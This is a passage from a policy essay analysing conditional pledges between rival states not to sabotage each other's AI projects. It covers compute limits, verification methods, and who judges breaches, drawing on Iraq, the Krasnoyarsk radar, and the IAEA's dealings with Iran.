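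A vague line still suits a threat better than a promise, and the earlier invented example shows how much it can weaken A's offer. In that example, A attacked violators 70% of the time and compliers 10% of the time, so B did better to comply if its loss from an attack was at least about 1.7 times its gain from cheating. If a vague line leads A to attack compliers 30% of the time, the loss has to be at least 2.5 times the gain. If A also becomes less sure when B has cheated, and attacks violators only 60% of the time, the loss has to be at least 3.3 times the gain.

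The legal comparison also leaves out the courts. People accept a duty to take "reasonable" care partly because an independent judge decides what it means and earlier cases give them some idea of what to expect. B has neither protection if A interprets the limit it set. An independent body with a record of past decisions would make a vague standard easier to accept.

A pledge could keep some of the ambiguity by being precise only about which work is safe from sabotage. A might promise never to sabotage a declared training run below 10^25 FLOP, warn that it may act against fully automated AI research, and leave everything in between to consultation. B would know what it could do without risk, and A would keep the flexibility that Hendrycks and Khoja value. But the pledge would be of little use to B if most of the work it cared about fell in between.

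### Automated research and other activities

Hendrycks and Khoja favor a limit on an activity, automated AI research. They expect that such research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give A time to act. MIRI replies that the process could be too fast for anyone to identify and stop, and that the start of automated AI research is about the latest point at which a state could draw the line.

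Recent figures from Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, show how hard it would be to draw the line. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026 (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). The share was under 1% in February, according to a Chinese news report on the same announcement (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

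Anthropic had not crossed a limit set at full autonomy, but it might well have crossed the one in the Multi-Sovereign strategy, which refers to AI systems doing a substantial share of AI research. If two states had agreed in February on a limit of, say, 10% of research led by AI, the company would have exceeded it within six months, perhaps before the states had finished negotiating the inspections.

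A rival would find the measurement hard to trust. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how the company carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. AI "leads" on this scale when it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The top level means nobody needs to be involved. B could stay below the top level by keeping a supervisor who approved everything. A would see the same chips doing the same work and would need B's internal records to tell the difference.

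The share of work that AI leads is also an imperfect guide to the sudden acceleration A fears. IFP, an American policy institute, found limited evidence up to August 2026 on whether partial automation was speeding up AI progress overall, and says even full automation might only keep the existing trend going. It proposes that experts identify the research activities likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that exceeded a threshold would have incentives to move people and chips into safety research or spreading the use of existing AI. IFP leaves open whether the thresholds should depend on speed. A speed limit would address A's worry more directly, but A could measure the speed only after some of the progress had happened.

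For now, a limit set at full autonomy has the advantage Schelling saw in asking an opponent not to start something, because the rival would not have to give up anything it already has. That advantage may not last long, since IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated full automation by 2028.

MIRI's drafts also restrict research by people. The September version covers any improvement to frontier methods that would make models more capable or more efficient. The November version narrows this to research that would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification. Such rules could give A early warning, because a new method may appear long before anyone uses it in a large training run. But a threat of sabotage is poorly suited to enforcing them, because if a researcher in B published a forbidden method, A could not undo the publication by disabling a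 data center.

B might also promise not to use a model in certain ways, such as to attack the computer networks that control nuclear weapons. Barnett expects limits on running models to be much harder to enforce than limits on training them. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but can run a copy on a few. B could begin a forbidden use without building or training anything new, so A might have no warning. Large deployments are easier to limit, since running thousands of automated researchers would still require a large cluster. Existing regulation offers little precedent. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing rules based on training compute and finds that none places any obligation on inference, the running of a finished model.

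### Keeping the limits up to date

A fixed compute limit becomes looser every year because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing required falls by a factor of three each year, while Barnett cites estimates ranging from three to sixty. At a factor of three, a training run of 10^24 FLOP two years from now would produce a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. The limit would be a hundred times looser after a little over four years, or after less than 14 months at a factor of sixty.

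To hold capability steady at the slower rate, the states would have to cut the cap to about 10^23 FLOP after two years. They would also have to lower the hardware limit from 16 H100-equivalents to one in about two and a half years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the computing required by a factor of about seven. The agreement restricts research as well as computing because better algorithms would otherwise let AI keep improving under the cap.

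If nobody revises the cap, B can comply and still end up with the model A feared, and A then has little reason to keep its promise. But revising the cap is risky for B, because a tighter cap can turn a permitted project into a breach.

Both of MIRI's drafts let the head of the technical body change the training and hardware limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change expires after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. In the September draft, the Council decides by majority if it can't reach consensus within 24 hours, so other states could tighten the limits over B's objection. The November draft requires consensus, so B could block a cut that A considered essential. A would then have to accept an outdated limit or abandon the pledge.

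The states could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing on a schedule at the start. It would lower the cap by two-thirds each year unless both decided otherwise, and it would protect training runs already under way. B could then plan its projects around the cuts. But the schedule would depend on an accurate forecast of progress. If progress turned out to be sixtyfold a year, the cap would be 20 times too high after the first year, and A would be asking for an emergency cut.

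## How compliance would be observed

To keep a conditional pledge, A needs to know whether B's declared data centers are within the limits and whether B has others it hasn't declared. These questions require different evidence. A can learn a good deal about a site it can visit from a meter on a power cable, but the meter won't help it find undeclared sites.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) break the problem down further in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper. At a declared site, A has to establish that B did the computing it reported, that this computing was within the limits, and that the chips did no other large job. Elsewhere, A has to establish that B has no large stock of hidden chips. B needs to get past only one of these checks and would presumably choose the weakest, so even perfect instruments at every declared site would achieve little if B could hide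 10,000 chips in a warehouse.

The paper covers only large-scale computing, which it defines as thousands of advanced chips running for several months. At 40% utilization, 2,000 H100s would perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in two months, four times what MIRI's agreement would allow in one run. The cap of 10^27 FLOP in the example of states A and B would be easier to check than MIRI's cap, which would require A to have more precise instruments and access to much smaller facilities.

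### What A can see from outside

A can already use satellites, without anyone's permission, to see where B is building, how much power and cooling equipment a site has and, in infrared, how much heat it gives off. But satellite images can't show whether a site is running a forbidden training run or serving a chatbot to customers, which was the dispute over B's undeclared site in the earlier example.

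Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, accept that spies and hackers can bring back important information, but doubt that a state could reliably follow all the computing in a rival's data centers without the rival's help. Evidence from spying is also hard to share. If a state announced that an informant had seen a forbidden training run, other governments would have to take its word for it.

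Outside observation is more useful for discouraging B from leaving large sites off its declared list, because outsiders might detect them. B could try to hide a site underground or even underwater, but few companies have built an underwater data center, and Baker and colleagues point out that hiring one would create more potential witnesses.

### What instruments can show inside a declared site

Suppose B declares a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents and lists the training runs it carries out there. A could roughly check the list with power meters, using the chips' electricity use to estimate how much computing they did and comparing that with what the declared runs needed. If the chips used more power than those runs would explain, or the runs seemed unusually slow, B might be running something else.

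The estimate would have a margin of error, and B could hide any work too small to exceed it. If the margin were 5%, an invented figure, B could conceal about 5 × 10^24 operations a month at this site. That is five times MIRI's cap but about 0.5% of a 10^27 cap.

Network taps could reduce uncertainty about whether the rival is keeping to the limits. These devices sit on the cables between servers and record random samples of the data passing through. Analysts check whether the samples fit the work the rival has declared, but they can learn little from encrypted data unless the rival shares the key. Many chips also exchange data through proprietary hardware, which manufacturers would have to redesign before taps could record that traffic.

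A third method is to repeat part of the work. B hands over its code, its training data and saved copies of the model from different stages of the run. Computers that both sides trust then re-run randomly chosen segments and check whether the results roughly match B's. This can expose a false account of how B trained a model. But B might prepare data that makes an invented history look real, and researchers don't yet have a complete set of tests for such fakes. Re-running also covers only the work B has reported, so A would still need meters or taps to look for unreported work.

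B would be reluctant to hand its most valuable models to a rival, so Harack and colleagues propose a way to check compliance without doing so. Equipment at B's site produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters that fixes what the data was without revealing it. B later takes the data to a neutral data center that both states have built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the data matches the string, run the agreed tests and release only the result. For example, A would learn that the run had stayed under the cap, but nothing else about the model.

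A meter or network tap with a hidden function could spy on B's chips or sabotage them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two states agree on simple, open designs, take random samples apart and keep the devices off the internet. These precautions would matter more here than in most agreements, because A would be installing equipment beside the chips it has threatened to disable.

AI chips could also keep signed records of their own work. Some chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which lets several parties run an agreed program on private data without seeing one another's data. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected the code together and then ran it on private data from more than one of them. Harack thinks that others could use this approach at scale today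 for ordinary commercial models, but that relying on current versions would be foolhardy if the United States or China tried hard to break them.

The participants in that demonstration all wanted it to succeed, but a state hiding a training run would try to make the chips report false information. The record of chip security is not encouraging. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break an Intel security component in 2020, even though it had a high security certification. Design flaws in hardware are usually permanent, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

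In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-center computing, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Separate devices such as network taps might take several months of focused work to build and deploy, while new features inside AI chips would take several years to spread. If two rival states signed a pledge soon, they would have to rely at first on information from satellites, spies, staff and inspectors.

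### Looking for sites that B has not declared

B can prove that it has a data center by showing it to an inspector, but proving that it has no others is much harder. Counting advanced chips helps most. If A can account for 95% of the chips B has acquired, B's hidden capacity is limited to the remaining 5%, plus any chips it has made in secret.

A chip register would record where each chip is and who owns it, from the factory until its destruction. Inspectors would check random samples. Registering new chips is mostly a matter of organization, but tracing those already sold would be much harder. Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-center chips in 2023 alone, by one estimate. If 1% of those were missing and B gathered them in one place, 40,000 H100-equivalents could pass MIRI's cap in about 17 hours, though they would need about two years to reach 10^27 FLOP.

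Employees can also provide evidence, which requires no new technology. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in papers on several leading models, finding 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Under a formal whistleblower program, such employees could meet foreign verifiers regularly in person, report anonymously and earn rewards. Verifiers could also interview staff and check their answers for inconsistencies.

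The more people work on a secret project, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If, for illustration, each of 300 employees had an independent 1% chance of reporting a breach, there would be a 95% chance that at least one did. With 30 employees, the chance would be 26%. B could therefore protect a secret project by giving it to a small, closely watched team. AI makes this easier, because a project that automates its research needs fewer researchers. If the pledge forbids automated AI research, breaking it would remove many of the people who might have reported the breach. Builders and maintenance workers would remain, but they might not know what the chips were doing.

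The two 2025 studies disagree somewhat about how far to rely on such evidence. Baker and colleagues think whistleblowers or interviews could each, in principle, cover every part of the problem, though they say it is unclear how effective either would be. Harack and colleagues consider both too unreliable to be the only check on an agreement. The more cautious view seems right for a pledge under which a mistake could lead to an attack.

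Challenge inspections can follow up a suspicion from any of these sources. At the undeclared site in the example, inspectors could count the chips, examine the network and look for customer traffic. States know how to run such visits from earlier arms control, but inspectors have to know where to go. They may also arrive too late, because a large site can exceed MIRI's cap within hours. Finding the chips would still be enough to show a breach of a hardware limit, but to show a breach of a limit on training runs, inspectors need records of past work, which B could have erased.

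### How much an alarm would tell A

Each of these methods will sometimes miss a breach and sometimes raise a false alarm. To judge an alarm, A has to consider the rates of both errors and how likely B was to cheat in the first place.

Take some illustrative figures. There is a 5% chance that B has broken a limit during the period A is checking. A's monitoring detects 80% of breaches, and it raises an alarm in 10% of the cases where B has complied. In 1,000 such cases, B would cheat in 50 and A would detect 40 of them. B would comply in the other 950, but A would still get 95 false alarms. Only 40 of the 135 alarms would be real, so the chance of a breach after an alarm is

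(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 30%.

If A attacked after every alarm, about seven in ten of its attacks would be against a state that had kept its word.

Suppose A follows every alarm with a second, independent check that has the same error rates. The second check would confirm 32 of the 40 real breaches and about 9.5 of the 95 false alarms. The chance of a breach after two alarms is 32 out of 41.5, or about 77%. If the second check found nothing, the chance would fall to about 9%.

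Waiting for a second alarm would hardly change B's incentive to comply. By the earlier formula, B does better to comply when (*q* − *p*) × *L* > *G*. If A attacks after one alarm, the chance of attack is 80% if B cheats (*q*) and 10% if it complies (*p*), so B's loss must be at least about 1.4 times its gain. If A waits for two alarms, *q* falls to 64% and *p* to 1%, and the loss must be at least about 1.6 times the gain. Waiting therefore cuts the risk to a compliant B by nine-tenths, and the difference grows if A repeats the process every month. Over a year of full compliance, B would have a 72% chance of at least one false alarm from a single monthly check, but only an 11% chance that both checks would give false alarms in the same month.

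All this depends on the checks being independent. If a satellite photograph of the cooling towers misleads A, a second satellite's photograph of them will probably mislead it in the same way. If half of the false alarms had a cause that would also set off a false alarm in the second check, the chance of a breach after two alarms would be only 38%. A would do better to follow a satellite photograph with an inspection or a power reading than with another photograph.

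The chance that an alarm signals a real breach also depends on the starting estimate. An official who thought B had a 20% chance of cheating would put the chance of a breach after one alarm at 67%, while a colleague who started at 1% would put it at 7%. They could agree on how reliable the instruments are and still disagree about whether to act, which is one reason it matters who weighs the evidence.

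### Whether A would be watching the right things

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that MAIM requires states to observe more than they can. Chips and data centers are imperfect signs of how close a rival is to superintelligence, because better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek developed its R1 model, which surprised American officials in January 2025, with far less infrastructure than its American competitors used. Progress could also be too fast for intelligence agencies to follow and happen in many laboratories at once. Spying could itself cause a crisis, since an agent sent to check on a rival's project could also steal its secrets.

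Arnold worries that the United States could misjudge China's progress in either direction. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, wrongly conclude that China was racing ahead, and sabotage its AI projects. Or American agencies might miss a powerful new model design until China had already won.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. A frightened state with poor information might attack anyway, and MAIM at least gives it milder steps to take and reasons to talk. This is a fair defense of MAIM as an improvement on an unregulated race. It is less helpful to a state considering a conditional pledge, because B would accept the pledge only if it expected A to recognize compliance.

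A pledge can avoid part of Arnold's objection by setting the limit as a number of operations or chips. A then only has to check that number, rather than work out how close B is to superintelligence. With such a limit, Arnold's point about algorithms is a reason to keep the number up to date. His points about speed and scattered laboratories still apply.

### A threat that needs the evidence it is meant to win

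*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular. A state can't credibly threaten to attack when a rival crosses a line unless it can tell that the rival has crossed it, and it may need inspections to tell. MIRI says the state could instead threaten targets it can already see, including ordinary AI projects or targets unrelated to AI. But MIRI thinks such blackmail would be unprecedented and that states would have good reason to resist it.

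Hendrycks and Khoja don't address the charge directly. Their closest reply is their plan for states to begin with spying and add agreed checks later. They argue that states won't rush to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that deterrence would provide one.

The sequence could work if the early evidence were good enough to support a rough threat. A can already find most very large data centers, so it could threaten those without knowing exactly what each was used for. But many of them would be complying with the limits, and A's early mistakes might make B less willing to let inspectors in.

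The charge is weaker against a conditional pledge, because A can offer its promise in return for inspections instead of relying on the threat alone. A could also treat refusing an inspection as a breach in itself, which it could recognize without knowing anything about the computing inside. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear verification already treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. Even so, B would have little reason to trade its secrets for A's promise unless it thought A could find and damage its projects without inspections.

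### Evidence that could help an attacker

B may also have an honest reason to refuse, which outsiders could mistake for guilt. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that monitoring must reveal enough to assure others that a state is complying without revealing so much that it threatens the state's security. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, a summary of a seminar by Vaynman, adds that information for monitoring can expose other capabilities or targets. Harack and colleagues recount that in Iraq, Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime.

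Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the trade-off is especially severe for AI (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*). They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look alike and the technology is used throughout both sectors. Nuclear inspectors could visit a power plant without learning much about a country's conventional forces, but inspectors of AI would probably need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models, which could reveal a great deal about the country's economy and armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe would rather have leading states and companies agree to keep military AI recognizably different from civilian AI, for example by running it on distinct hardware.

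Their argument is strongest against limits on how B uses AI. A compute cap applies equally to civilian and military runs, so A needs to know how large a run was but not its purpose. The proposed neutral data center could in principle let A check the run's size without seeing the model. At a military base, though, even a visit to count chips might reveal too much. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment so that later inspections are less threatening.

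A conditional pledge requires B to reveal its sites to the state that might strike them. This may do B little harm in the case of the largest data centers, because Epoch AI already publishes the locations of many of them. A full register would help show that B was complying, but it would also list smaller clusters that A had not found. B might use those to resume a training run after an attack on its main site, so listing them would help A do more lasting damage if A broke its promise. Inspections would also reveal details that satellites can't capture, such as how the power, cooling and network equipment fit together inside a building.

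Baker and colleagues are less worried, pointing out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. They suggest that states could protect declared data centers through deterrence and shielding. But a data center, unlike a nuclear base, generally doesn't help its owner retaliate, so B would have to rely on its other forces to deter an attack. Shielding could also conflict with the pledge if A followed MAIM's advice to treat heavily fortified sites as a sign of hostile intent. Karl Mueller observes in the same collection that a state can't both protect itself as fully as possible and reassure a rival by staying vulnerable.

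Cryptographic commitments might reduce the risk. B could give A a commitment to its whole register without revealing any of the entries. If A found a suspicious site, B could open that site's entry to prove it was already on the list. B could also open a few other entries, chosen at random, for inspection. A would gradually learn some locations but never receive a complete list of targets.

Harack and colleagues also raise the possibility of monitored data centers in containers, which a military could move to undisclosed places. A could check the computing without knowing where it happened. This would protect B much better, but if the monitoring exposed a breach, A wouldn't know where to strike. A might accept that for a small share of B's chips, but probably not for all of them, because it would then have no known target to threaten.

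## Who decides that a limit has been broken

Even with good monitoring, A can only estimate how likely it is that B has cheated, and two officials can read the same alarm differently. Somebody has to decide whether the evidence justifies a breach finding, which is a decision that B has broken a limit and that A's promise no longer fully protects B. In the example of states A and B, a joint commission makes this decision. The pledge could instead leave it to A alone, to a technical agency or to a wider council that votes. It could also use an automatic trigger, so that a specified event ends the promise unless someone intervenes.

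| Judge | Bias | Speed | Use of secret evidence | B's power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | High, since A may want to attack anyway | Hours | A can use everything it knows | None |
| A and B jointly | Each side favors itself | As slow as the slower side likes | A must show its rival what it knows | Complete |
| Technical agency | Lower, but governments control its money and access | Days to years | Can follow up tips from spies with its own inspections | B can obstruct inspectors |
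| Wider council by vote | Members vote with their allies | Days to months | Many governments would see it, so A may hold it back | Only with enough allies |
| Automatic trigger | Depends on who or what sets it off | Instant, or after a fixed delay | Often unnecessary | Little, unless B can tamper with the trigger |

MIRI's two drafts set up both a technical body and a council, but a state may attack before either has ruled, so the council's finding restrains A only if A chooses to wait for it.

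### Iraq and the missing judge

The quarrel over Iraq in 2002 and 2003 shows what can happen when an agreement does not make clear who judges violations. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs. In November 2002 the Council's *Resolution 1441* found Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations, meaning a violation serious enough to put the ceasefire in question, and gave it a final opportunity to comply.

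Under paragraph 4, false statements and failure to cooperate would be a further material breach and would be reported to the Council "for assessment." Under paragraph 12, the Council would then meet to "consider the situation." But the text did not make clear whether the Council had to reach a decision at that meeting before anyone could attack.

The record of the UN Security Council's *4644th meeting* (2002) shows that all 15 members voted for the resolution and then explained it differently. The American ambassador said it contained no "automaticity" on the use of force, but added that if the Council failed to act decisively, the resolution would not stop any state from defending itself or enforcing earlier resolutions. The French ambassador described a two-stage process in which the Council would judge how serious a violation was. Mexico's ambassador went further and said that force would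 require the Council's explicit agreement.

Four days later, Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, told the attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, that the Council was basically telling Iraq to "comply or else." Goldsmith answered that "the question was who was to decide the 'or else'," according to *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action*, part of the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war. He initially thought that only the Council could decide.

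By 7 March 2003 Goldsmith thought there was a reasonable case for using force without another resolution, but that a court might well disagree. He warned Tony Blair, the prime minister, that Britain would need hard evidence of non-compliance and that the inspectors' views would be highly significant. On 12 March, Blair and Straw concluded that they had no chance of winning a majority in the Security Council. The next day Goldsmith decided that the better view was that force would be lawful. His office then asked Blair to confirm that Iraq had committed further breaches, calling this "a judgment for the Prime Minister." Blair's office did so a day later.

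The Iraq Inquiry found it unclear what grounds Blair had relied on. The letters did not mention the inspectors' views, and Blair had neither requested nor received considered advice on the evidence. Years later, when the Inquiry asked Goldsmith whether Blair could decide that Iraq was in further material breach, he answered "No"; only the Security Council could. The invasion began on 20 March 2003, and searchers afterward found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

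Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years, and the UN Security Council had unanimously found it in breach, so the British and American complaint had some basis. The dispute was about the further finding that would release them to use force. Ambiguity on that point had helped everyone agree in November 2002, but it left each government free to decide for itself in March 2003 who should make that finding. A and B might be tempted to leave the same ambiguity in a pledge. If A's promise is to mean much, the text has to state whether a named body must find a breach before A may attack.

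### The pretext problem

A state that already wants to attack gains by finding a breach, because it can then present the attack as enforcement. A might want to hold back B's economy or end B's lead in AI even if B had kept every limit. A would then have reason to interpret doubtful evidence against B, or to demand an inspection hoping that B would refuse. Since B would expect this, even an honest finding by A would convince few people.

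A could also help to cause the breach. Iran's deputy foreign minister accused his country's enemies of this in September 2026, after the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, passed a resolution reporting Iran to the Security Council. He said they had attacked Iran's inspected nuclear sites, disrupted verification, and then used the disruption as a "pretext" for the resolution, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). The charge is only partly fair, because the board's main complaint was about uranium traces at undeclared sites and Iran's failure to explain them, and both long predated the attacks.

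If A pledged not to sabotage B's AI projects while B kept to its limits, A's hackers could disable the power meters at one of B's data centers, and A could then cite the missing readings as a sign of cheating. The pledge could say that a monitoring gap caused by an attack is not a breach, but B might then stage an attack on its own meters to hide a violation. Spare instruments of a different design would help with both problems.

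Someone would also have to judge whether A had broken the ban on pretexts in MIRI's drafts. The ban doesn't list the aim most likely to tempt A, setting back a competitor's lawful AI industry. An attack with that aim would violate the requirement that the action be necessary to prevent superintelligence, but the council would examine this only after the data centers had been destroyed.

### A breach nobody will declare

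If a finding needs B's consent, A can't use it as a pretext, but B can block a true finding. Other governments may also keep quiet because they are B's allies, want to save a negotiation, or fear that A will attack as soon as they agree that B has cheated.

Both problems weaken B's incentive to comply by narrowing the gap between its chance of being attacked if it cheats (*q*) and if it complies (*p*). With the single monthly check described earlier, *q* was 80% and *p* was 10%, so B did better by complying if its loss from an attack was at least 1.4 times its gain from cheating. If A also looks for excuses and attacks a compliant B 40% of the time, the loss has to be at least 2.5 times the gain. If A instead always waits for a joint commission, which never accuses B falsely but confirms only 10% of real breaches because B blocks confirmation of the rest, the loss has to be at least ten times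 the gain. These figures are invented, but they show that a pledge can be nearly useless even if the judge never makes a false accusation.

The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk is the classic case of a breach that two states could not agree to declare. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build new early-warning radars only on the edge of their territory, facing outward. The rule existed because a large radar deep inside the country could help guide a nationwide missile defense, which the treaty banned. In 1983 American satellites found such a radar under construction in Siberia, hundreds of miles from the nearest border and pointing across Soviet territory.

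The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. The treaty's forum for such disputes, the Standing Consultative Commission, had delegations from the two states but no neutral member to settle the matter. President Reagan's administration told Congress in January 1984 that the radar was almost certainly a violation, and a year later dropped the "almost certainly." Moscow replied with accusations about American radars in Greenland and England. In 1987 it let members of the US Congress visit the unfinished site, but it still did not admit a breach.

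In October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the treaty. He said the leadership had taken some time to learn the whole truth about it. By then the Soviet Union had agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States had stayed in the treaty throughout and had not attacked the site.

So the dispute ended peacefully even though the joint procedure had no power to decide it. But that took six years and a great change in Soviet politics, and the circumstances made it unusually easy to wait. The radar was enormous, took years to build, and posed little danger until it was finished. An undeclared data center under construction would be fairly similar, but B could finish a training run and move the model before the delegations had agreed on an agenda.

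Shevardnadze's remark suggests that B's delegates might deny a breach in good faith if a company or a military office in B broke a limit without telling the government. A procedure that gives B time to investigate itself would then be worth a short delay.

### What the November council could block

Under the November draft by Scher and colleagues, challenge inspections need the Executive Council's consensus, as breach findings do, so the United States and China could each veto them. In the example, B could veto A's request to visit the undeclared site, which would leave the commission with only A's satellite photographs. Each Council member can also veto decisions by the technical body.

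But A would still have the technical body's evidence and the right to act on its own judgment, so it wouldn't need a finding. Whenever the two states disagreed, the arrangement would work much like judgment by A alone, even though it looks like joint judgment.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the September version, makes blocking harder. Its 15-member council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected for two-year terms, each with one vote and no veto. A majority could order an inspection in the United States or China, and could find either in breach. In both versions, though, the inspected state has to approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changes the number. B could cause some delay by objecting to inspectors, unless the two sides had agreed on the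 lists in advance.

Washington and Beijing may well prefer the November rules, since neither is likely to let eight other governments decide whether its largest data centers have lost their protection, but the rules are weak for the same reason. The drafters defend the small council partly because it reflects who holds power over AI and partly because fewer members can change the rules faster.

### Iran and the limits of a vote

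IAEA inspectors gather evidence, and the agency's director general reports what they found. A board of 35 governments then votes on whether the facts amount to non-compliance, and the UN Security Council decides on any penalty.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had failed to comply with its obligations, the first such finding in 20 years. According to the board's resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran had not declared nuclear material and activities at three sites that were part of a secret program that ended in the early 2000s. Since 2019 Iran had failed to give credible explanations, and the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted to weapons.

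UN Geneva (2025) reported that 19 members voted for the finding, three voted against it and 11 abstained. The finding would have failed if it had needed two-thirds of all members, or 24 votes. So would three later resolutions on Iran, which received 19 votes in November 2025 (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*), 21 in June 2026 and 23 in September 2026. MIRI's September draft requires a majority to find a violation but doesn't specify whether abstentions count, which could decide the case on a council of 15.

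The board tried to separate its finding from any response. It put off deciding when to report to the Security Council and expressed support for the talks between the United States and Iran, which were due to resume that weekend. Iran answered at once that it would build a new enrichment plant "in a secure location," according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025). Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined the attack nine days later.

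The finding probably did not cause the attack. Rumors of an Israeli strike were circulating before the vote, and an operation of that size takes far longer than a day to prepare. But the timing shows that a judge may have little control over how others use its finding. The board had not authorized anyone to use force, yet its decision gave an attacker a justification to cite. Members of an AI council would know this when they voted, and some might therefore abstain even if they thought B had cheated.

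The formal route was much slower. The board did not report Iran to the Security Council until September 2026, 15 months after its finding, and Russia and China could still veto any penalty. By then Iran had long refused inspectors access to the bombed sites, saying the attacks had made access impossible, and the agency could not verify what had happened to the country's near weapons-grade uranium. By acting before the formal process had finished, the attackers had also made the agency's later work much harder.

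The Iranian case is more encouraging about secret evidence. In 2018 Israel publicly accused Iran of keeping nuclear material in a warehouse at Turquzabad, and inspectors later found uranium particles there, so the board could rely on the agency's own samples rather than Israel's word. Scher and colleagues mention that the IAEA has also used satellite pictures and documents from governments. An AI agency could check a tip about hidden chips in a similar way, by sending inspectors to count them. A tip about a finished training run would be harder to confirm if B had erased the records.

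### A trigger that reverses the veto

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in a deal with six major powers, in return for sanctions relief. The other parties worried that Russia or China would later protect Iran with a veto. Their solution, known as snapback, changed what the Security Council would vote on.

Any participant in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal could notify the UN Security Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance." The notice would lead to a vote on whether to keep the sanctions relief, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026) explains. If the Council did not vote within 30 days to keep the relief, the old sanctions would return. A veto normally helps the accused by blocking sanctions, but here a permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto the relief.

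France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. Mishra (2025) reports in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* that the proposal to keep the relief received four of the nine votes it needed on 19 September. A last attempt to extend the relief failed a week later. The sanctions returned on 28 September, a month after the notice, and the three accusers had not needed help from Russia or China. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* gives the same dates for the notice and the return of sanctions.

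Under snapback, three European governments still decided that Iran had broken the deal, and only the consequence was automatic. States also argued about who could trigger it. The United States tried in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. It claimed that the Security Council's resolution listed it as a participant and that its withdrawal had not changed this. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that the United States no longer took part in the deal's joint commission, and most of the Council rejected the claim. In 2025 Russia argued that the Europeans had no legal or procedural grounds either, and called them "chronic violators," according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. An AI pledge would have to state whether a country that has broken or left the agreement can still accuse others under it.

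The right to use snapback was also due to expire with the resolution behind it in October 2025, ten years after the deal's adoption, so the Europeans had to act or lose their leverage. A pledge with a fixed term could push A to make a finding it might otherwise have put off as the pledge nears its end.

A snapback procedure in a conditional pledge would end A's promise 30 days after A complained, unless a council voted to renew the promise. B would have that month to explain itself. But if A could veto the renewal, A alone would decide whether B had broken a limit, just with a delay. Mistakes would also be harder to accept than under a sanctions agreement, because governments can lift sanctions but can't undo a missile strike.

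A reversed vote seems better suited to inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, from which MIRI's drafters borrowed their challenge inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. If A and B adopted the same rule with a broad enough council, B could not block a visit to the undeclared site on its own, but a large majority could still stop A from demanding visits merely to harass B. The rule has had little testing because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

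The trigger could also be an instrument, such as a sealed counter at B's data center that registers a breach as soon as a run passes the agreed number of operations. It would be quick, and alliances would not affect its readings. However, a faulty sensor could register a breach that had not happened, and the counter would miss any run at a site that B had hidden. Either state might also try to hack it, B to hide a breach or A to fake one.

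### Six days for a seven-hour breach

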